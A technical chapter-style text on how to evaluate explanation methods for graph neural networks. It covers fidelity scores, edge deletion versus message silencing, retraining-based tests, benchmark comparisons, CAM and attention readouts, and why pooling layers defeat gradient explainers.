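The chemist's test, removing a group from a molecule and running the network again, can also be used to check explainers in general. If an explanation contains the edges that a prediction depended on, the score of the predicted class should fall when those edges are removed and stay high when only those edges are kept. Most papers on explainers report some version of this test, but the choice of version can change which explainer scores best.

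### Two scores for one explanation

Let f_y(G) be the network's score for class y on a graph G, let S be the explanation, and let G∖S be the graph without it. The two standard scores, averaged over N graphs, are

Fidelity+ = (1/N) Σ [f_y(G) − f_y(G∖S)],

Fidelity− = (1/N) Σ [f_y(G) − f_y(S)].

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) interprets a high Fidelity+ as a sign that the explanation was necessary for the prediction and a low Fidelity− as a sign that it was sufficient.

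The two-edge network used earlier to illustrate GNNExplainer, with logit 4m₁ + 0.5m₂ − 2, gives "yes" a probability of 0.924. Without edge 1 the probability is 0.182, and with edge 1 alone it is 0.881. The explanation "edge 1" therefore has a Fidelity+ of 0.742 and a Fidelity− of 0.043. For "edge 2" the two values are reversed. The survey also describes a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which is 0.836 for edge 1 and 0.074 for edge 2.

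A correct explanation can still have a Fidelity+ of zero. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a graph positive if it contains any edge. In a triangle, one edge is enough for the label, but removing it leaves two others, so the label stays the same. The paper proves that an explanation is necessary to any degree only if it overlaps with every minimal part of the graph that guarantees the label by itself. The same applies to a molecule in which either of two NO₂ groups is enough for the label. Low values of both Fidelity+ and Fidelity− therefore suggest that the graph contains redundant evidence, and the explanation may be correct.

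### Running the test

A test of one explainer on one kind of network has six steps.

1. Fix the class. This is normally the class that the network predicts on the full graph, and it stays the same after edges are gone.
2. Choose the output to read, either the logit or the probability.
3. Rank the edges by the explainer's scores.
4. Remove the top 10% of edges, then the top 20%, and so on, and record the fall in the output each time. Do the same while keeping only those edges.
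5. Repeat step 4 with the same numbers of randomly chosen edges.
6. Repeat everything with networks trained from different random seeds and, if the explainer itself is random, with several restarts.

In the first step, some papers use the true label instead of the predicted one. On a misclassified graph, this measures how well the explanation supports a class that the network did not predict.

The choice between logit and probability in step 2 matters most for confident predictions. Suppose removing an edge lowers a logit from 10 to 6. That is a large drop, but the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975, so the edge looks almost irrelevant if you measure by probability. The logit is better for finding what pushed the network towards a class, and the probability is better for checking whether the user would have seen a different answer.

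Explanations need to be tested at several sizes because larger ones have an unfair advantage. The whole graph, used as its own explanation, has a perfect Fidelity− of 0. Published curves can be misread because some papers use "sparsity" for the share of edges they keep and others for the share they leave out.

The random edges in step 5 show how much of the fall any removal would cause. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this check to eight graph models on eight node classification datasets. They ranked edges by gradient saliency, masked the top 10% within two steps of each test node, and subtracted the characterization score of random edges from that of the salient ones. This difference, or lift, averaged 24 to 31 points on a 100-point scale for three of the models and 14 or less for the other five. On Cora, a citation network, the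 lift was 30 points for GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, and 12 for a GCN. On Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN's lift was 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5.7 over five seeds, so a single run could easily have shown no advantage over random edges. An explainer that has worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

### Why planted motifs are not an answer key

Synthetic datasets let one compare an explanation with the planted motif, but an explanation can be true of the model without matching the motif, because the network may have found another way to predict the label. In BA-2Motifs, the motif that determines the label is either a house, which has six edges, or a five-node cycle, which has five. If the random parts of the graphs all had the same number of edges, a network with a sum readout could tell the classes apart by the total edge count. Every edge would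 then matter equally, so a perfect explainer would give them all the same score, and its AUC against the motif would be 0.5.

An explanation can also score well without being true of the model. On Tree-Cycles, a rule that marks every edge on a cycle would score well without running the network.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reject planted motifs for this reason in *Measuring What Matters*. This goes a little too far, because motifs are useful once somebody has shown that the network needs them. Yue and colleagues did this for the Motif dataset by classifying graphs with and without their motifs. Even then, the network may need only part of the motif, such as the triangle in the roof of the house, and an explainer that correctly returned just that part would get a lower score.

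### Graphs the network has never seen

Deletion tests don't require known correct explanations, but they feed the network unusual inputs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an NO₂ group has only two edges, while the molecules in MUTAG are far larger. Training makes a network accurate on typical molecules but doesn't constrain its output on a three-atom fragment. A correct explanation can therefore have a poor Fidelity− because the network handles the fragment badly.

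In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) observed this on MUTAG. The embeddings of explanations taken from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. Fidelity+ has the same problem in reverse. On BA-HouseGrid, a dataset of graphs that contain either houses or grids, Amara and colleagues removed edges in the worst possible order, irrelevant ones first, and the network's accuracy still fell.

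They also ranked explainers by a score based on Fidelity− and found that its ranking did not match the planted motifs. On a dataset of graphs made from images of digits, the inverse of the correct answer ranked first. They attribute this to the unfamiliar inputs, but size may explain this case too. The motif covers about a quarter of the edges in that dataset, so the inverse keeps the other three quarters, and a network will often give the same answer on most of a graph as on all of it.

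### Three repairs

GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues propose, lets the network get used to the damaged graphs before testing it. It has four steps:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the dataset.
2. Remove the top fraction t of the explanatory edges from all graphs, in training and test data alike.
3. Continue training the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat for t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on.

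The GInX score at t is 1 minus the test accuracy, so it is high if the missing edges carried information that the network cannot recover. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

If accuracy falls by 0.4 after the first 10% of the edges and then stays level, EdgeRank is 0.4. If the same fall happens between 70% and 80%, EdgeRank is 0.12.

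With this extra training, removing the irrelevant edges of BA-HouseGrid first no longer lowered accuracy, while removing the motif edges first lowered it sharply after 10%. Amara and colleagues then tested explainers on six graph classification datasets and reported that Grad-CAM (another gradient method), integrated gradients, PGExplainer and two other methods did no better than random edges, but GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did well.

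A verdict of "no better than random" is weak evidence against an explainer. On all but one of the datasets with planted answers, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones, so the test could not show that an explainer was bad on those datasets. Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network relies on pattern A, but pattern B would work equally well. If A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B and accuracy stays high, so A looks unimportant although the original network depended on it. GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the label the edges contain. This is useful for auditing a dataset's planted motifs, but it is only indirect evidence about the network that a user wants explained. Amara and colleagues recommend it for occasional validation because it takes a lot of computation.

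Robust Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and changes the graph less. It removes each explanatory edge with probability α₁ instead of removing the whole explanation. When the ordinary test would delete everything else, it keeps each of the other edges with probability α₂. It averages the fall in score over many random draws. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. The experiments used α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.9 and 50 draws.

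Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by gradually degrading the planted motifs, dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits. Ideally, the correlation would be −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−.

| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
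| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

(GIN, the graph isomorphism network, sums the messages from each node's neighbours without scaling them.) The robust scores are nearly perfect except in the last row, where every score has the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task. But they use the planted motif as the standard of comparison, so the experiment has the same weakness as other motif tests. The last row could also mean that the network did not use the grid.

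Small perturbations are also poor at detecting edges that matter only in combination. With α₁ = 0.1, both edges of an NO₂ group are removed together in only 1% of draws. If the network changes its answer only when both are gone, the robust score will barely reflect their importance.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) combines the two approaches. It fine-tunes the network once on inputs with randomly removed parts, then limits and randomises the removal during the test. Because the fine-tuning doesn't use explanations, the network cannot learn the label from the shape of what an explainer removes, as it can in GInX-Eval. The experiments deliberately degrade an explainer, so that the correct ranking is known, and check whether the score reproduces that ranking. This avoids the need for planted motifs, but the score still describes a fine-tuned copy of the network.

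### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

All of these procedures remove edges, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Deleting an edge takes it out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as the node degrees a GCN uses to scale its messages. Silencing an edge sets the message along it to zero and leaves the graph unchanged.

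Suppose node v has three neighbours, a, b and c, whose messages are 3, 3 and 6. The layer averages the messages, so each has a coefficient of 1/3 and the result is 4. The test then removes the edges from a and b. Deleting them raises c's coefficient to 1, and the result becomes 6. Silencing them leaves c's coefficient at 1/3, and the result becomes 2. If a high value supports the label, the two edges count as evidence against the label under deletion and as evidence for it under silencing.

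Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same result under two conditions. Adding a message of zero must not change the result of the aggregation, which holds for a sum but not a mean, and the coefficient on each message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. GCN violates the second because its coefficients depend on node degrees. GATv2, an attention network, violates it because the weights of a node's neighbours must add up to one. In small untrained networks, the largest difference in the logit between the two operations was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

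The choice between deleting and silencing edges also applies when an explainer ranks them. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients with a gate between 0 and 1 on every edge. Placing the gate before the network computes degrees or attention gives a ranking based on deletion, while placing it on the finished message gives one based on silencing. They tested each ranking by both deleting and silencing the top 0% to 50% of edges, in steps of 10%, and scored it by the area under the curve of the fall in the logit.

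The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, in 22 combinations of dataset and architecture (GIN, GCN or GATv2). Each combination had 40 networks, trained with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. Explanations were computed for up to 50 test graphs per network. The analysis treated the ten seeds as the independent observations, because results from different graphs and depths within a seed are not independent. The main comparison excluded the toxicity dataset Tox21 because its networks had learned almost nothing, which left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations.

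The nine GIN combinations served as controls because, in theory, both operations must give identical results for them. The largest difference in the logit was below 0.00001. The table shows five of the other 11 combinations.

| Network and dataset | Lead of the deletion ranking when deleting | Lead of the silencing ranking when silencing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-MultiShapes | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
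| GCN, Mutagenicity | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| GATv2, BACE | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| GCN, Synth-Dist | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

If the sum is zero, the gap between the two rankings is the same in both tests. The sum was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, so the relative scores depended on the operation. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better on the test that matched how it was built. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, a task about the distance between two motifs, the silencing ranking did better on both tests. In the eleventh, BA-2Motifs, the sum was not clearly different from zero, and it ranged from +0.43 for two-layer networks to −0.92 for four-layer ones.

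Other details of the test also changed the results. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the probability instead of the logit, a clear positive sum appeared on BA-2Motifs and disappeared on another dataset, SPMotif. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main experiment ranked these separately, so it could remove one direction of an edge and leave the other. When they ranked the two directions together, the sum was positive in all 11 combinations.

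The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. PyTorch Geometric's version applies its mask to the finished message, which matches silencing, although many evaluations then delete the edges. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept its ranking fixed and changed only the test, the logit score differed clearly in seven of 11 combinations, five in favour of silencing and two in favour of deletion. They also built a version that applies the mask before normalisation. Each version did better than the other on its own matching test in only four of 11 combinations. Restarts on the same graph often gave different results, and in a separate pilot the explainer did not converge even after 1,600 rounds, so much of this could be noise from the explainer.

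The experiment does not show that either operation is correct. Deletion fits a question about the graph, such as whether a molecule without this bond would get the same label, while silencing fits a question about the computation, such as how much the information sent along this bond contributed. Both can take the network outside what it saw in training, since deletion may create impossible molecules and silencing may produce internal values that never occurred there. A large score shows only that the output is sensitive to the chosen operation. Fidelity scores for GCNs and attention networks are therefore hard to compare across papers. SubgraphX uses yet another operation, setting node features to zero.

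The choice of test may also affect the ranking of well-known explainers. SubgraphX far outscored GNNExplainer in the paper that introduced SubgraphX. But when Di Mauro and colleagues deleted the same number of edges for each explainer, GNNExplainer's deletions changed the predicted label more often in seven of nine combinations. They caution against reading this as a general ranking, because SubgraphX chooses nodes rather than individual edges.

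### A benchmark that favours a simple method

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on node and edge classification and regression, using five datasets and two-layer GCN and attention networks. They generated about two million explanations. To compute their main measure, pertinence, they remove edges in the explainer's order and in many random orders, and count how often the explainer's order lowers the output faster at the same step. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or possibly lower because ties count against the explainer. For features, they substitute values from a node with a different prediction.

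The table shows the results for node classification. Compactness is the number of edges that must be removed to change the prediction, capped at 100. Lower values are better.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
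| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

GraphMask learns which messages a network doesn't need. Input×Gradient matched or beat the more complex methods in most comparisons on all four types of task, and took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation. Integrated gradients did about as well but took 0.7 to 1.3 seconds on three of the four task types.

Pertinence tests the ordering of the edges, but GNNExplainer's mask mostly reflects the sign of an edge's effect, as He and colleagues found. This mismatch is a more likely reason for GNNExplainer's weak edge scores than the one Nerini and colleagues give, a lack of access to the model's internals, because GNNExplainer trains its mask on the network's gradients.

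Nerini and colleagues tested only explainers that could score both features and edges on every type of task and had an open-source licence. This excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, GraphLIME and DEGREE, so the benchmark does not show that Input×Gradient beats them. The benchmark also has no graph classification tasks, so its results may not carry over to networks with a readout or pooling layers. The code is proprietary, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

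The benchmark's results conflict with those of GInX-Eval, where integrated gradients did no better than randomly chosen edges. The tasks differ, but GInX-Eval's retraining probably matters more, because a retrained network can learn to use other evidence in place of what was removed. Testing the existing network is a more direct way to find out what it relied on, so the benchmark strengthens the case for gradients as a baseline.

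### Malware and neutrinos

In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested explainers on a graph classification task. They trained a three-layer GCN to detect malware from control flow graphs, in which nodes are blocks of machine instructions and edges are the possible jumps between them. The network was 94.7% accurate. They then kept only the edges each explainer scored as most important and measured the network's accuracy on the reduced graphs. Accuracy was highest with integrated gradients, saliency and guided backpropagation (a variant of saliency), followed by PGExplainer, and lowest with GNNExplainer.

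The method of cutting out the subgraph mattered almost as much as the explainer. Taking the highest-scoring edges often produced disconnected pieces, although the original graphs were connected. The alternative starts from the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that touches the subgraph so far. With the same edge scores, this nearly doubled the accuracy for GNNExplainer at most sizes. The ranking of the explainers stayed the same, but a comparison between two papers with different cutting rules could easily have reversed it.

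In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) applied GNNExplainer to a network that classifies the traces of charged particles in neutrino detectors. The nodes are energy deposits, and a geometric algorithm draws the edges, which have no physical meaning. They extended GNNExplainer to learn six masks together and ran it on 16 graphs on which the network had performed badly. For an example event, Fidelity+ was 0.962 and Fidelity− was 0.960, meaning that the prediction changed drastically both when the explanation was removed and when only the explanation was kept. The mask values were nearly uniform, and none of the seven variants they tried, such as explaining one particle class at a time, did noticeably better.

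Voetberg and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer could not single out any edges, and they suspect that the graph contains too many redundant ones. But redundancy alone would normally make the prediction robust to losing some edges, which would give a low Fidelity+. The network may instead fail on any graph with many edges missing. Scores for random sets of edges of the same size would help to tell these explanations apart. A Fidelity+ of 0.962 would have looked excellent on its own, so there is good reason to distrust papers that report only one of the two scores.

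### A checklist

Before relying on an explanation, or on a published comparison of explainers:

- Look at Fidelity+ and Fidelity− together, at the same explanation size.
- Compare the explanation with random edges and with Input×Gradient.
- State the target class, whether the output is a logit or a probability, and how the explanation was cut out of the graph.
- State whether the test deletes edges or silences messages. If the network is a GCN or uses attention and the question does not settle the choice, run both.
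- Repeat the test with several trained networks and several restarts of the explainer.
- Use planted motifs only after checking that the network needs them.
- If every removal ruins the prediction, suspect the unfamiliar inputs before crediting the explainer.

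## Tracing a graph-level prediction back through the final readout

The final readout combines all node embeddings in one step, so an explainer can often divide its output exactly among the nodes, but there is more than one correct way to do it.

### Embeddings and input features get different shares

After one message-passing layer, the path a–b–c with features 1, 2 and 3 has the embeddings 3, 6 and 5, which a sum readout adds up to 14. Because each embedding mixes several features, the features' shares of the 14 differ from the embeddings' shares. Input×Gradient gives the features 2, 6 and 6.

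| Readout | Output | Shares of the embeddings of a, b, c | Shares of the input features of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 3, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 1, 2, 1.67 | 0.67, 2, 2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 0, 6, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

The two divisions differ most under the maximum. Only b's embedding reaches the output, so it gets all the credit. But that embedding is 1 + 2 + 3, so half of the output comes from c, whose own embedding gets nothing. The embedding shares show where the last layer collected the evidence. A chemist who wants to know which atom to replace needs the input shares, which show where the evidence came from.

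Deleting node a gives yet another number, 4, because the sum readout falls from 14 to 10. This fall consists of a's embedding (3) and the message that b no longer receives from a (1). It includes b's feature of 2, which had reached the readout as part of a's embedding.

Edges can also be given credit for a prediction. The 14 is a sum of seven terms, four of which are a neighbour's feature multiplied by an edge weight. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) expands a whole GNN into products of node features, edge features and activation patterns (which neurons are on or off), and computes each factor's contribution to each product. If each product is split equally among its factors, the edges a–b and b–c get 1.5 and 2.5 of the 14, and the features get only 1.5, 4 and 4.5. The features' usual shares of 2, 6 and 6 come from giving the edges nothing.

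### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a method from image classification that scores the nodes of the last layer. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to networks that average the node embeddings and pass the result to a single linear classifier. If F_kn is the k-th entry of node n's embedding, N is the number of nodes and w_k is the classifier's weight for entry k and the chosen class, the class score is

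y = Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_n F_kn = (1/N) Σ_n [Σ_k w_k F_kn].

The bracket on the right is node n's score. The derivation only swaps the order of the two sums, so it is exact. CAM then sets negative scores to zero, which hides the evidence against the class, so the scores on the map no longer add up to the network's output. CAM also leaves out the factor 1/N, which doesn't change the ranking of nodes within a graph but means that scores from graphs of different sizes aren't directly comparable. For example, a score of 6 adds 2 to the class score in a 3-node graph and 0.2 in a 30-node graph.

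Unlike CAM, Grad-CAM does not require a mean readout and a linear classifier. It replaces w_k by the gradient of the class score with respect to entry k, averaged over all nodes. For the network above, this gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor. For other readouts, the averaging can give misleading scores. With a maximum readout, the gradients for the embeddings 3, 6 and 5 are 0, 1 and 0, with an average of ⅓, so Grad-CAM gives the nodes scores of 1, 2 and 1.67, although small changes to the embeddings of a and c do not affect the output. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues) uses the name Grad-CAM for a version without the averaging, which gives 0, 6 and 0. Anyone who reports Grad-CAM scores for a network with a maximum readout should therefore state which version they used.

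Pope and colleagues compared the methods on two scene classification tasks and three molecular datasets. They measured contrastivity, the share of highlighted nodes that differ between the maps of the two classes, and CAM scored almost 100% on all five datasets. A high score is close to guaranteed with two classes, because training pushes the two sets of classifier weights in opposite directions. A node that scores above zero for one class therefore usually scores below zero for the other, and CAM discards negative scores. For the same reason, CAM's two maps together covered more than 90% of the nodes. Hiding the nodes highlighted by plain gradients reduced accuracy the most, but on the molecular datasets these were over 99% of the atoms, and hiding nearly a whole molecule would damage any prediction.

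The tests by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues are more informative. They trained networks to detect groups of atoms, such as a benzene ring, or a fluoride together with a carbonyl group, and checked whether the explainers highlighted those atoms. CAM and integrated gradients did so most accurately. In another test, they trained networks on data in which a second, irrelevant group increasingly occurred alongside the group that determined the label. As the networks came to rely on both groups, CAM and integrated gradients increasingly highlighted both. The explanations therefore followed what the networks had learned and not just the rule behind the labels, which answers part of the objection to planted motifs. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM with a GCN, and integrated gradients for networks that CAM cannot handle.

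CAM also takes little computation because, according to Kakkad and colleagues, it needs only the last layer's embeddings and the classifier's weights. But in their 2020 survey, Yuan and colleagues warn that its central assumption, that the final embeddings reflect the importance of the input nodes, may be false. In the toy graph, a and c contribute two thirds of b's score of 6. After three layers, a highlighted atom may get its score from an atom three bonds away. CAM works well for finding a compact group of atoms, because the information behind each score comes from nearby, but it is unreliable for deciding which atom within the group matters.

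One can trace the prediction from the embeddings back to the inputs with Input×Gradient or integrated gradients, or choose a network whose prediction can be divided exactly among the inputs. *APEX* achieves this exact division with polynomials. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses dynamic linearity, meaning that for each input the network acts as a linear function whose weights depend on that input.

### The mean's denominator

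With a mean readout, removing a node also changes the number the network divides by. Deleting a from the path leaves b and c with embeddings of 5 each, so the mean rises from 4.67 to 5, even though a's feature contributed a positive 0.67. Setting a's feature to zero but keeping the node gives embeddings of 2, 5 and 5, so the mean falls to 4, a drop equal to a's contribution.

If one removes only a node's embedding h from the readout and leaves the message passing alone, the mean m falls by

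(h − m)/(N − 1).

The test therefore measures whether the node is above average. If all nodes have the same embedding, removing any one of them changes nothing.

This distorts fidelity scores. Suppose a molecule has 18 atoms, the three atoms of its NO₂ group each have a last-layer score of 6 for the class "mutagenic", and the rest have 0. The class score is 1. Removing nine irrelevant atoms doubles it to 2, and keeping only the NO₂ group raises it to 6 (ignoring changes in the messages), which gives a Fidelity− of −5. The irrelevant atoms lowered the score only by increasing N, so they were not evidence against the label. To measure contributions, it is better to set embeddings or features to zero and keep N fixed, because deleting atoms, like deleting edges, measures how the model scores a smaller graph.

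### The maximum and the second sick neighbour

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) showed how the choice between sum and maximum changes an explanation. In its synthetic task, nodes are people who may be sick or immune, and a sick person infects every neighbour who is not immune, except along virtual edges. The network predicts each person's state after one step. It uses the sum or maximum to combine the messages arriving at a node, while a readout uses the same functions to combine all the node embeddings of a graph and has the same problem.

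In one example, a healthy person has two sick neighbours. With sum aggregation, the explanations included both neighbours as possible sources of the infection. With max aggregation, all three explainers (squared gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation) identified only one. The maximum passes on a single input, so a backward pass attributes the prediction to that input alone, even if the two are practically equal.

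Switching to a sum to get fuller explanations can make predictions worse. In another example, the network with sum aggregation wrongly predicted the state of an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, because many small contributions added up, while the network with the maximum got it right. But the maximum did much worse than sum or mean at predicting how well a molecule dissolves in water, probably because solubility depends on the whole molecule. The aggregation therefore has to suit the task, and the explanation method has to work with that aggregation.

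Layer-wise relevance propagation can divide the output of a max readout among its inputs without changing the network. In the backward pass only, it replaces the maximum with the Lp-norm, (Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the maximum as p grows. Each input xᵢ then gets a share of xᵢᵖ/Σ xⱼᵖ. With p = 2, the embeddings 3, 6 and 5 get 0.77, 3.09 and 2.14 of the output of 6.

Baldassarre and Azizpour object that this can spread credit over many unimportant inputs. Suppose two sick neighbours send messages of 1 and fifty healthy ones send 0.2. With p = 2, each healthy neighbour counts for 0.04, so together they count for 2, as much as the two sick ones. With p = 4, the healthy neighbours' share falls to about 4%, but a sick neighbour that sends 0.7 gets only a quarter of the credit of one that sends 1, so no value of p suits every graph.

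Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest a search instead. For each input, it tests whether the network would give a similar prediction if that input were the maximum, and it divides the credit among the inputs that pass. Suppose the toy network with a maximum readout predicts "high" when the maximum is 5 or more. Replacing b's 6 with c's 5 would keep the label, but replacing it with a's 3 would not, so b and c share the credit. Baldassarre and Azizpour don't test the idea, and they leave some choices open. "Similar" needs a tolerance. Real embeddings also have many entries, and the network takes the maximum of each one separately, so different nodes can supply the maximum for different entries. An implementation must therefore specify whether to swap one entry at a time or all of them together.

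Even without a search, the runner-up is worth checking. Removing b's embedding from the readout lowers the maximum only from 6 to 5, although b had all the credit. If c's embedding rose from 5 to 6.1, the output would rise by only 0.1, but all the credit would move from b to c.

### When attention weights show importance

An attention readout computes

h_G = Σ αᵢhᵢ, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where a small network computes the score sᵢ from the embedding hᵢ. The weights αᵢ add up to one and cost nothing extra, so it is tempting to use them as the explanation. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which introduced a gated form of this readout for images cut into patches, concluded that the weights make a reliable heatmap.

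Suppose three nodes have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a linear classifier gives their embeddings class scores of −2, 4 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its class score gives contributions of −1, 1.2 and 0.2, so the node with the most attention is the strongest evidence against the class. With a linear classifier, the weights are proportional to the contributions only if all nodes have the same class score. The quantity to report is therefore the product of weight and class score, which is CAM with the attention included. This product is no longer exact if further nonlinear layers follow the readout. Unless the embedding is very large, a weight near zero shows that the node's embedding hardly affected the prediction, but the node's features may still have reached the output through a neighbour.

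In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues add that one set of attention weights cannot show which of several classes a node supports, and that it misses nodes that provide strong evidence only together. They work on pathology slides, where the network cuts each slide into patches and pools them with attention. This is an attention readout on a graph without edges, and the best evidence on such readouts comes from pathology.

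Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, compared six explainers across 60 combinations of dataset, patch encoder and architecture. They removed patches from most to least important, then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. The table shows each explainer's average rank, with random scores included as a seventh method.

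| Explainer | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Running the model on each patch alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Input×Gradient, attention, squared gradients | 4.4 to 5.9 |

Attention was almost always much less faithful than the top three methods, and pairwise comparisons placed it in the same group as random scores. It did somewhat better on classification than on the other tasks. Two of the three architectures also let patches exchange information before pooling, so the result does not reflect the readout alone.

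The winning method would not transfer well to graphs, because a node on its own receives no messages. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches for the test creates no unfamiliar inputs, since these models already handle slides with varying numbers of patches. Deleting nodes from a graph lacks this advantage because it changes the messages their neighbours receive, but the test can be adapted by running message passing on the full graph and dropping embeddings only at the readout.

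Rescaling the attention weights for display adds a separate error. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false positives in the attention heatmaps of tumour-free slides, while class probabilities computed for each patch correctly marked most of these regions as negative. The heatmaps rescaled each slide's weights to run from 0 to 1, so at least one patch appeared in the strongest colour even on a slide with no tumour.

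Attention inside message-passing layers, which the ATT baseline used to score edges, differs from attention in the readout but explains predictions no better. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that it performed poorly as an explanation, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations* (2024) found that averaging it over layers is not enough to explain a network.

Javed and colleagues propose a readout that gives exact contributions. A standard network computes ψ(Σ αᵢhᵢ), where ψ is the classifier. Theirs computes Σ ψ(αᵢhᵢ), so every patch gets its own positive or negative score for each class, and the scores add up to the output. On three pathology datasets, this was about as accurate as the standard version or better. They prove that the scores are proportional to Shapley values if the attention weights stay fixed. Actually removing a patch changes those weights, because the softmax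 redistributes the patch's weight among the others, much as removing a node changes the mean's denominator.

The same change would work in a GNN, with scores for last-layer nodes instead of patches. But a sum of separate node scores cannot represent every rule. For example, it cannot represent a rule that requires exactly one of two groups of atoms if the groups are too far apart for messages to connect them.

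## Why pooling layers defeat the usual explainers

In a network with pooling layers, the nodes that reach the final readout are either supernodes that blend several atoms of the molecule or the few atoms that the layers kept. CAM can still divide the output among these nodes, but this doesn't show a chemist which atoms mattered or why the pooling layer formed those supernodes.

### Two tasks

The usual task is to explain a trained GNN's prediction. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) defines this as treating the GNN as a black box and finding a compact subgraph of the input that explains its output. A network with pooling layers fits this definition because it still turns a graph into a label. A user can delete a bond from a molecule's graph, rerun the network and see whether the label changes, without knowing that the network shrinks the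 graph. Ying and colleagues likewise presented GNNExplainer as suitable for any GNN.

The other task is to explain why the layer merged two atoms or dropped a third. Identifying an important subgraph does not explain this. If an explainer returns the NO₂ group of a molecule, the pooling layer may have merged its three atoms, kept the nitrogen and dropped both oxygens, or spread all three over every supernode. The explainer could return the same subgraph in each case.

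In their survey of graph pooling, published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Liu and colleagues wrote that the interpretability of pooling methods "remains largely unexplored". They considered this a particular problem in research on drugs and diseases, and suggested extending existing GNN explainers to pooling. (The grouping may not always be worth explaining. According to *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures* (2026), networks with hierarchical pooling often fail to outperform simpler ones without it.)

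### A choice with no gradient

In a small example, a pooling layer keeps two of four nodes. Each node has a scoring feature, which the layer uses to score nodes, and a value, which the readout sums. The only edge runs from node d to node b and adds w times d's scoring feature to b's score, where w is the edge's weight.

| Node | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 |
| b | 1 + 1.5w | 4 |
| c | 2 | 0 |
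| d | 1.5 | 0 |

At w = 1, b's score is 2.5, so the layer keeps a and b and the output is 5. As w falls, the output stays at 5 until w reaches 2/3, where b's score equals c's. Below that, the layer keeps c instead of b, and the output is 1. The edge therefore accounts for 4 of the 5 points.

Gradient methods miss this. The output is flat on both sides of 2/3, so the gradient with respect to w is zero at w = 1 and almost everywhere else, and Saliency and Input×Gradient give the edge a score of 0. Integrated gradients are not complete here, since the attributions sum to 0 while the output changes by 4. More integration steps do not help, because completeness requires an output without jumps.

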